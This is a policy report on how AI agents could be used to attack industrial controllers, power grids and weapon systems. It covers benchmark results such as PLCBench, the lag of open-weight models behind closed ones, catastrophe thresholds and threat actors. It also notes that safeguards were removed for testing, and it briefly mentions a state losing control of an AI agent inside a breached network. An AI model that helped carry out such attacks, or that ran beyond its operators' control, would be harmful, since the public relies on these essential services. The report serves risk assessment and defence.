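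Of the 62 runs that changed a relevant value without a lasting effect, 40 disturbed the process briefly and 22 did not disturb it at all. Lasting effects were much less common when the process was more difficult. With a single tank, 25 of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value had a lasting effect, compared with 11 of 33 when four tanks affected one another. A real treatment plant or refinery has far more than four connected parts.

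The overall numbers hide a large gap between the models, however.

| Model | Runs with a lasting effect, out of 48 | Controller and process combinations beaten at least once, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and caused a lasting effect in 38 of them. The other four models together changed a relevant value in 97 runs and caused a lasting effect in 37. Most of the models therefore often failed to turn access into damage, but the best one rarely did, at least on these simple processes. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and it would be unwise to assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would struggle where Kimi K2.7 did.

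GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only nine of the 16 combinations. This unreliability might not matter to an attacker who can choose from hundreds of similar waterworks, but it would matter more to one with a single target, because a failed attempt could alert the staff.

The experiment had no operators to intervene, and it did not test whether separate safety systems would have helped or measure damage to equipment or effects on a whole plant. The agents received a description of the process and a goal, which a real attacker would have to work out. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that not knowing a particular controller or a simple process no longer hinders the best agents much.

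### Plans for attacks

In October 2026 the cybersecurity company Frenos published a larger but less direct test. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a particular objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan.

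Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and their safeguards can be removed. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, and the best American one scored 5.2%.

These results are hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test or check whether the advanced models that did badly lacked the ability or refused to help. Frenos says its set-up was relatively simple and that better tools might have improved the scores. This is plausible, but the company benefits if infrastructure owners are worried.

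The models started with information that a real intruder might need months to collect, and they did not have to carry out their plans on equipment that behaved unexpectedly. PLCBench shows how much can go wrong when a plan is carried out. However, Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt an essential service.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

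The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban those who misuse it and withdraw it. None of this is possible once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because people can keep copies on their own computers and strip out the safeguards. When open-weight models catch up with closed ones in an ability, it becomes available to everyone. Defenders have roughly until then to look for flaws in their own systems, which they can do with the best closed models.

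AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI matched each new open-weight model with an older closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February. On the range The Last Ones, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the 7-month figure less certain because it has only a few ranges. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

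Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. In a test with 41 known vulnerabilities in a web browser component, the best models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

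Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, quickly narrowed that difference. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) describes tests on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model released in June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights five months later, in November, so AISI judged that the lag between open and closed models had broadly held. But closed models had improved so much in the spring that the same lag now gives everyone access to a much more capable attacker.

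One of the new ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security advice. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The one-run difference could easily be chance. Neither model completed Zero Energy, so for now only closed models can do that.

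*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that successful attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. AISI had to disable Mythos 5's safeguards to test it, but it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it, and the model refused nothing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights. This may have weakened the model, but it still matched Mythos 5.

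OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an equally capable one will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. An open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy might come sooner, since the older GPT-6 Astra also solved it. These dates are only an extrapolation from a handful of models, and a government or developer could prevent such a release. Defenders aren't completely safe before then either, because the intruder in Monterrey got plenty of help from closed commercial models.

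In a few months, owners can change default passwords, take controllers off the internet and install some overdue patches, but they cannot replace all the old controllers that have no way to check who sent a command. Most of these will still be in service when the next few generations of open-weight models arrive, and owners will have to rely on restricting who can reach the controllers.

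## Could a small group using AI cause a catastrophe?

An AI agent can now break into a defended office network for less than $200, and before long anyone may be able to download a model that can do the same. The argument that a small group will use such models to cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. AI supplies the expertise that small groups have lacked.
2. A group can run many copies of a model, so AI supplies labour as well.
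3. Some groups want to harm large numbers of people, or have nothing left to lose.
4. Critical infrastructure has flaws that attackers can use.

Each premise is at least partly true, and hardly anyone disputes the fourth. But a group could meet all of them and still only cut power to one town. The argument also has to explain how one successful attack would lead to very large damage, and most of the disagreement is about that.

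### How large is a catastrophe?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, calls economic damage of $20 billion a year catastrophic. One anonymous participant objected that attacks involving AI already cost the world far more than that. Another comment compared such attacks to earthquakes, which people cannot fully prevent but can prepare for and recover from. Both points are reasonable, but a yearly total from many separate crimes is different from a single attack that cripples a region.

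The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, estimates that a single cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage (*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, online by the end of January 2026). The grid serves 330 million people, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, so the attack would have to black out nearly a third of them.

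A hundred million people without power for seven days is 700 million person-days, so the estimate implies about $143 in damage per person per day. This looks plausible. The accidental blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the US and Canada and cost the US an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. If people lost power for about a day on average, that comes to $80 to $200 per person per day.

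The table compares GovAI's scenario with three real blackouts. The figures for Berlin come from IEEE Spectrum's *Rising Attacks on Power Grids Push Utilities to Prepare*.

| Event | Without power | Duration | Number affected × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's $100 billion scenario | 100 million people | 7 days | 700 million |
| Accidental blackout, 2003 | 50 million people | About a day on average | 50 million |
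| Arson in Berlin, January 2026 | 45,000 households | Up to 5 days | At most 225,000 |
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | At most 56,250 |

By this count, GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times as large as the Ukrainian blackout. GovAI estimates that it is roughly 10,000 times as large as any grid cyberattack on record. The count treats each Ukrainian customer as one person, but a customer is one metered connection, which may serve a family, a shop or a factory. If each customer stood for two and a half people, the factor would fall to about 5,000. It would rise again if most customers got their power back in well under six hours.

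Blackouts may also cost more than GovAI assumes. Insurance Journal describes a scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which hackers cut off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern US, causing losses of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. Even the lower figure is about $2,600 per person, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's scenario. At $2,600 per person, attackers could cause $100 billion of damage by blacking out about 38 million people, rather than the 100 million needed at GovAI's figure. This comparison is rough because the two blackouts don't last equally long.

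### The problem of many targets

GovAI studied two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascade, in which each failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep the power off while engineers try to restore it. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck, so there is no one secret that an AI model could reveal to make the attack possible or that AI developers could withhold to prevent it.

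GovAI thinks attackers would be limited by their capacity to coordinate, because they would need to combine different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The US has more than 7,300 power plants, run by many companies with many kinds of equipment. Attackers would have to break into many sites, learn how each one works, stay unnoticed at all of them until the last was ready, and then act at roughly the same time. In Ukraine, the attackers spent at least six months preparing to do this at three companies.

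Staying unnoticed becomes harder with every target. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 2% chance of discovering the intruders before they act. The chance that no company discovers them is 94% with three companies and 13% with 100. If each of the 100 companies has a 5% chance of discovering them, it falls below 1%.

Even if one company discovered the plan, the attackers could still succeed unless that company warned the others in time. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) judged in an older memo that American efforts to share such warnings were at an early stage. Attackers also may not need to succeed everywhere. CFR points out that in the Lloyd's scenario, an invented case for insurers, attackers caused a widespread blackout by disabling only 10% of the generators they targeted.

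The US government had not examined the problem very thoroughly. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, an older audit, found that the federal security rules for the grid were not based on any assessment of a coordinated attack on widely separated targets. Federal assessments agreed that a cyberattack could cause widespread outages, but disagreed on how large they would be.

### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

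GovAI published its analysis before Zero Energy, PLCBench and the other strong test results of 2026. Those results, and some newer evidence from industry, support the premises about expertise and labour.

*Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Claroty, a security company that sells protection for industrial refrigeration equipment, recently used AI to repeat six months of its own research on such equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Claroty already knew what there was to find, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably need longer.

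Skilled labour for attacks has become cheap too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, argues that a shortage of this labour was the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing it. A hundred break-ins would cost about $17,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Breaking into real networks would cost more, and the attackers would first need a comparable model without safeguards.

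It is less clear whether AI agents can also coordinate. Some of what GovAI means by coordination is work that software does well, such as tracking hundreds of targets and sharing what one agent learns with the rest. Agents also help a group keep its plans secret, because replacing fifty accomplices with agents leaves fewer people who might go to the police.

Other parts of an attack look harder. The attackers would need to know how a regional grid responds when many things go wrong at once, and they couldn't rehearse that on the real grid. Zero Energy and the other ranges each simulated only one organisation, and even the best agent in PLCBench was unreliable. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and leave the same traces, so a defender who recognises one copy may be able to recognise them all.

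Attackers have already disrupted hundreds of sites with similar equipment in one campaign. In October 2026 hackers interfered with the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French supermarkets, and a broader wave of attacks across Europe followed in November. The security company Recorded Future believes that an Iranian government-backed group or an affiliate was probably responsible, but has not determined whether AI played a role. The attackers didn't need to learn a new process for every shop. A power grid is much more varied, but failures can spread through it in a way that they can't between supermarket freezers.

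The results since January therefore weaken GovAI's conclusion but do not overturn it. A small group may now have the skill and labour for each separate attack. But nobody has yet shown that AI agents can maintain access at a hundred different companies and then keep the power off for a week while thousands of engineers try to restore it. Testing a team of agents against several defended utilities at once would provide better evidence of whether they can than another test on a single network.

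### Why GovAI prefers a $10 billion threshold

AI developers often set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. GovAI concluded that the $100 billion attack would not make a good threshold for costly measures aimed specifically at that scenario.

One reason is that a model that let low-skilled people run such a complex operation would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so developers would already have had reason to act. This is reasonable, but safeguards don't always carry over from one field to another. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons doesn't prevent hacking.

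GovAI's other reason is that the most powerful states may already be able to carry out such an attack, and outside an active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

GovAI says attacks that cause $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier." If a day without power costs $143 per person, attackers would have to cause about 70 million person-days of outage, for example by cutting power to 35 million people for two days. They might not have to hold off repair crews for a week. The 2003 blackout, which was an accident, came close to this size. AI models would presumably also become capable of attacks at this lower threshold sooner, while developers and utilities still had time to respond.

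Such an attack would still be at least 500 times as large as the Ukrainian blackout of 2015. But one piece of malware has caused that much damage outside the grid. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread by itself to companies around the world through unpatched Windows computers. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that NotPetya halted the shipping company Maersk for a week and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

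NotPetya suggests that the constraint GovAI identified matters much less for some kinds of attack, because malware that spreads by itself needs very little coordination. Most of NotPetya's damage was to office IT, which companies could rebuild, and it didn't cause a blackout. A small group seems much more likely to cause $10 billion of damage with this kind of malware than to black out a third of the US.

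### Who would want to do it?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but thinks it is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Most people who could use AI to attack infrastructure have reasons not to cause a catastrophe.

| Actor | Usual aim | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money | Police attention, and the need for victims who can pay |
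| Hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) | Publicity | Weak organisation, and often no wish to kill |
| Violent extremists | Harm or attention for a cause | Limited skill, and easier methods available |
| Powerful states | Advantage over rivals | Retaliation |
| A regime or movement facing defeat | Survival or revenge | Shortage of time and means |

States carry out most known attacks. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Intelligence agencies look hardest for states, so their true share may be lower.

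*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quantifies what different attackers might attempt. One model is of a criminal group of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. This is a small group in the sense used here, but it wants a ransom of about $1 million, which a victim couldn't pay if the economy collapsed. In another model, a state-level team prepares to knock out part of the US grid. It aims to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing damage that would clearly provoke retaliation, and about a million customers lose power. So even the most capable attackers in these models would affect far fewer people than GovAI's 100 million.

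Criminals can misjudge how much disruption they will cause. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that a ransomware campaign in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the group responsible said publicly that it wanted money and had not meant to create problems for society. The group shut down within days, under pressure from the US government. A criminal group that used many AI agents would have more chances to make such a mistake.

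Extremists come closest to satisfying the third premise, but they have other means of attack. Left-wing activists carried out the arson attack in Berlin, which left some households without power for five days. Measured in household-days, it may have been up to four times as large as the Ukrainian blackout, and the attackers didn't need to understand a control system. Most such groups would have no reason to switch to hacking until AI made it at least as easy as setting a fire. Hacking would, however, let them strike from abroad and in many places.

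A regime facing defeat may no longer care about retaliation. Iran is the nearest current example. It is at war with the US, so GovAI's point about restraint outside active conflict doesn't apply. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that Iranian hackers had "taken the gloves off" and that geopolitics was driving the increase in industrial hacking more than AI. Yet the known damage is limited to local disruptions, such as spoiled food and changes in water pressure. Iran may be unable to do more, or it may still have something to lose, and the public evidence fits either explanation.

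Iran's hackers have a state behind them. A defeated militia or a cult without state support might be equally desperate, but it would have less money and could not shelter its members from the police. An attack on many targets also benefits from months of quiet preparation, which a movement close to collapse may not have. AI could shorten that preparation.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and the wish to kill on a large scale. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, many more in Russia, and assets of as much as $1 billion by some estimates. Its members included chemists, biologists and doctors.

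The cult tried for several years to make biological weapons, but these attempts are not known to have harmed anyone. It had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. It also built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. In March 1995 the leaders learned that the police were about to raid the cult. They had a batch of sarin made in a hurry, and members released it on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, counting one victim who died in 2020, and injured thousands. The police arrested Asahara within two months.

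The attack was terrible, but far smaller than the cult had intended. Aum had more expertise and money than nearly any other extremist group, and still struggled to turn its knowledge into a working weapon. In desperation, it attacked earlier than planned and with a worse weapon. An AI model that only answered questions would have given Aum more knowledge, which it already had.

The comparison with Aum may understate the risk of software attacks. An AI agent can write, test and correct code within minutes, whereas Aum's chemists had to build a factory and keep it secret from the neighbours. Aum's failures are a better guide to the later part of an attack on infrastructure, when the attackers have to produce a physical effect in a system they can't practise on.

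In 2000 Japanese police discovered that software companies linked to Aum had written programs for about ten government agencies, including the defence agency, and for dozens of companies. The customers had often hired a contractor and did not know who did the work. These programs gave Aum an opportunity for sabotage, but nobody has reported any. The leaders who had planned the sarin attacks were in prison by then, so the people with access may not have shared their aims.

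### Forecasts and how they have held up

Former officials disagree about how likely a very large attack is. In Axios' *The Big One*, former CIA director Michael Hayden called an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps in one year or five. He named Russia as a possible culprit because he considered it "more desperate" than China. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, worried that attackers would disable backup systems as well as the power, and that nobody can control who gets access to AI.

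Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, gave more weight to deterrence. He said states know that the US would respond to an attack and might not limit its response to cyberspace. But he also thought a state could cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent inside a system it had already broken into. Most of the experts who spoke to Axios considered a deliberate strike no likelier than escalation by accident. The same danger applies to a small group, which would probably have less control over its agents than a state has. By December 2026, Nakasone was telling Sabin that Iranian hackers had become more capable and more willing to use their abilities.

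Hayden's forecast is hard to test because he gave no size and only a loose date. The UK agency's forecasts are more precise. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks by 2027. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means about a 25 to 35% chance. The agency expected skilled people to remain involved.

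Two AI models solved Zero Energy without human help, which suggests that this forecast was too cautious about the technology. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The forecast may still hold for real attacks, since nobody has documented an advanced attack that ran from start to finish without people. Events with a 30% chance also happen fairly often, and the agency had warned that technical surprises were likely.

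The NCSC also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. That prediction now looks less accurate because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

The agency's predictions about less skilled attackers have been more accurate. It wrote that AI would help novice criminals and hacktivists "from a low base", mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. This fits the low-skilled attacker of February 2026 who took over devices with weak passwords, and perhaps the intruder in Monterrey. The agency also predicted that AI would mostly improve existing methods. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on familiar methods, such as exploiting known flaws and using stolen passwords.

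Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks by September. Attackers may need time to adopt new tools, or defenders may not notice the more careful attackers.

In its latest forecast, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. A group of ten criminals could plausibly do this, because they would only need to breach one poorly defended hospital or water company. They would have a reason to keep the damage reversible, since victims pay to get their systems back.

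## Can weapon systems be hacked, nuclear ones included?

Professional testers have often hacked into conventional American weapon systems with little effort. A hijacked weapon could do far more harm than a ransomware attack on a hospital, but governments classify most of their test results, so it is hard to tell how well their weapons are protected. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the United States, where auditors and an independent test office report to Congress. Much less is public about nuclear weapons, and the main dangers there are different.

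### Tests of conventional weapons

In its 2018 audit, GAO reviewed cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes tested had mission-critical vulnerabilities, flaws that could stop a weapon from completing its mission. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet.

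The weapons' operators often did not notice the intrusions. One team of testers worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no attempt to hide. When testers restarted one system to put it out of action, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed without explanation. In another case, the detection software detected the intruders, but it always showed a red warning, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

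Some programme offices already knew about the flaws. One office had fixed only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities again to take control of the system. Officials said that they had a solution, but that it had not been applied because of a contractor's error.

GAO traced much of this to the Pentagon's priorities. Until around 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its office networks, and many weapon programmes began without any high-level cybersecurity requirements. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a generation of weapons whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity. Progress after that was slow. In a 2021 audit, GAO found that three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements.

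### Could a small group do the same?

Two people are a small group, and GAO noted that the test teams used fairly basic tools. But the testers had permission to test the systems, and officials from one programme complained that they had more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from another programme complained that the testers had asked for details of the system's design.

The testers and the National Security Agency (NSA) dismissed these complaints. They thought extra access made up for the tests' limits and gave a more realistic picture of a moderate or advanced attacker. Most tests lasted only a few days or weeks, and one team had just 41 hours, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years. Testers also could not attack some networks, including a contractor's corporate network that one weapon relied on.

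This is a good argument if the attacker is Russia or China. It is weaker for a small group, which may have plenty of time but has no spies to steal the design documents. GAO mentions one weapon that kept out remote users but not insiders or "near-siders", people who can physically reach a system without being authorised to use it, such as a visitor on a tour of a ship. It would have kept out a group working from another continent. AI could replace much of the testers' skill, but the group would still need access to the system.

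The tests also took place before the weapons entered service, so the developers had a chance to fix what the testers found. But the testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw. They generally ignored industrial control systems, which ships use to run engines and fire suppression. The tests therefore show that serious flaws were common, but not how many of them an outside group could have reached.

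Disabling a weapon by hacking it is also much easier than firing it. In some tests, parts of a system shut down when testers only scanned it, and one test had to stop for safety reasons. To fire at a chosen target, attackers would have to make the weapon accept the target, arm and launch, and get past physical switches and a crew who can intervene. GAO describes teams that disrupted systems, altered data and took over operators' screens, but none that aimed and fired a weapon. AI agents in PLCBench similarly struggled to turn access to a controller into a lasting physical effect.

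Known attacks on armed forces have mostly involved spying or disruption. In 2009 US officials confirmed that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to watch video from American drones, because the signal was not encrypted. The militants could not steer the drones. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its military intelligence service disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukrainian forces relied on. The attack disrupted communications but did not interfere with the weapons themselves.

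Disruption like this matters most in a war. An extremist group that switched off a warship's radar for an hour in peacetime would embarrass the navy but probably hurt nobody. Losing radar for an hour during a battle could get the crew killed, and the attackers might be helping a state, intentionally or not.

### Test results since 2018

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs an independent office that judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In its report for fiscal year 2022, DOT&E warned that shortages of staff and resources limited its ability to test systems against teams imitating a hostile state's hackers. The following year, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had critically disrupted missions. An air gap does not prevent this kind of attack, because a weapon that communicates by radio has to receive signals. But the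 attacker needs a suitable transmitter and usually has to be within range.

More recent results appear better. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 6 of the 12 systems it assessed that year were survivable, meaning they could keep working under attack, compared with 40 of 132 in the previous nine years. Survivability covers missiles and gunfire as well as hacking, but the systems that fell short in 2025 did so mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack.

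Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more out of 12 would pass about one time in eight by chance. The systems also differ from year to year. DOT&E judged only 16 of 26 test programmes fully adequate, and its listed limitations included some networks and subsystems being off-limits to cyber testers.

In 2024 Air Force testers evaluated the service's deployment-planning software, but they did not collect the data that DOT&E needed to judge whether it could survive a cyberattack. The Air Force still approved the software for full deployment that December. DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme the following July.

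### Fewer people checking

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E. He argued that the office did redundant work and slowed weapons deliveries to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cuts could speed up delivery but risked removing independent oversight.

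Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show how deep the cuts were.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian positions at DOT&E | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Positions in the Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The cyber programme has recovered nearly all its positions, while the office as a whole has about half as many as before. But the staff who oversee aircraft, ships and vehicles also judge whether those weapons can withstand hacking. Some of them told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

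The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because DOT&E merged some entries on its list. But many new weapons are not on the list. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of these fast-track programmes.

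The cuts make it harder to know which weapons are vulnerable, although the army, navy and air force still run their own tests. If future reports describe fewer flaws, that may be because fewer people looked for them. The cuts do not by themselves make any weapon easier to hack.

### The Pentagon's new priorities

While cutting the test office, the Pentagon also promised to take the security of its weapons more seriously. In May 2025, David McKeown, a senior cybersecurity official, said that the department published analyses of the risks to its weapons, but that he did not think the military commands understood what those risks meant for their missions. He wanted more comprehensive scorecards to explain this (Breaking Defense, 2025).

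AI has made old, minor flaws more worrying. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks. Stanton said his field used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but AI can now combine several seemingly insignificant ones into an effective attack. He also said the number of zero-days had grown tenfold. He was talking about networks, but the point also applies to weapons, because programme offices that can't fix everything will tend to leave minor flaws for later.

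Stanton was also wary of using AI agents for defence, because an agent that changed a network setting might cut off the radio of a soldier under fire. He would not allow one on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing.

The Pentagon's main remedy is zero trust, an approach that assumes intruders may already be inside a network, so it checks every user and device each time they request access. DOT&E's 2022 report found that even partial use could help if experienced defenders supported it. The Pentagon has since extended zero trust to operational technology (OT). However, Perez notes in *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* that the guidance sets no deadline for OT, while ordinary IT systems must meet their target by the end of fiscal year 2027. DefenseScoop adds that the guidance can apply to a weapon's power source but not to its internal targeting or firing systems. The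 Pentagon planned separate guidance for those.

In April 2026 the Pentagon joined civilian agencies in publishing wider advice on zero trust for operational technology. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in a DoD CIO statement that it was pursuing this "at an accelerated pace". *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that by 3 December defence leaders were working to secure legacy hardware as part of a department-wide push. Legacy hardware is the right place to start, because it is the hardest to patch and newer weapons often depend on it. But the guidance has no deadline, which makes it easy to postpone, and the office that could check the results has half its former staff.

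### Three nuclear dangers

Two dangers deserve at least as much attention as the often-imagined one of a hacker remotely launching a nuclear missile.

| Danger | What an attacker would have to achieve | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised launch | Fire a weapon without a valid order | Isolated networks, coded locks and the two-person rule |
| Blocked launch | Stop a valid order from reaching the weapons | Several separate ways of sending the order |
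| False warning | Convince leaders that an attack has begun | Different kinds of sensors, and human judgement |

Blocking a country's ability to launch could be dangerous, because nuclear deterrence rests on each side believing that the other could retaliate. A government that feared losing contact with its weapons might feel pressure to use them early, and its enemy might be tempted to strike first.

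### Barriers to an unauthorised launch

The systems that carry US launch orders are separate from the internet, so an outsider would need an insider's help or would have to tamper with a component before the military installed it. The orders also carry codes that crews use to check that the orders are genuine.

Many weapons also have a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts, so an attacker can't keep guessing. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because he feared that allied troops or an American officer might use one without permission.

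Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. To launch a land-based US missile, two officers in an underground launch centre have to act together, and normally two more in a second centre have to do the same. Someone who took over a single computer would still need these officers to launch a missile.

These barriers depend on how the military uses them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear policy, claimed that the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that the code would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

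Safeguards on nuclear weapons also differ by country. British submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from shore, so that they can retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the government. The main barrier to an unauthorized launch is that several people on board have to cooperate. Pakistan says its weapons have code locks of its own design, but outsiders cannot check how well they work.

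None of this protects against an order that is genuine but mistaken. In the US, only the president can order a nuclear attack, and the two-person rule does not apply to that decision. Launch crews confirm that the order is authentic, but they cannot check whether the president had good reasons for it.

### The 50 missing missiles

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for about 45 minutes with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of all the land-based missiles in the US.

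Five underground launch centres shared responsibility for the 50 missiles and took turns checking their condition. A computer at one centre began sending messages out of turn, which interfered with messages from the other four. The missiles returned error codes, and crews took the centres offline and restarted them to restore contact. The Air Force traced the fault to a poorly seated circuit card. It said an aircraft could still have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it.

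For a while the crews could not monitor the missiles or launch them from underground, though the missiles were never close to launching. The five centres were meant to back one another up, but they shared communication lines, so one faulty card disrupted them all. No hacker was involved, but an attacker who could reach those lines might have had the same effect.

The crews also couldn't tell at first whether it was a breakdown or an attack. During a crisis with Russia, the same 45-minute incident might have looked like the start of a war. According to Blair, President Obama was dissatisfied with the explanation and ordered a wider investigation, which found other deficiencies.

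### False warnings

Computers have already produced false warnings of nuclear attack. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused more false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely detected five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was probably an error because a real attack would involve far more than five.

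In each case, people had reasons to doubt the computer. During the two American alarms, officers checked with satellite and radar operators, who had seen nothing unusual. The US looks for missiles with satellites that detect the heat of a launch and with radars on the ground. To fake an attack, a hacker would have to produce matching false signals in both systems at the same time, on isolated networks. This is probably beyond any small group, even one with a very capable AI agent.

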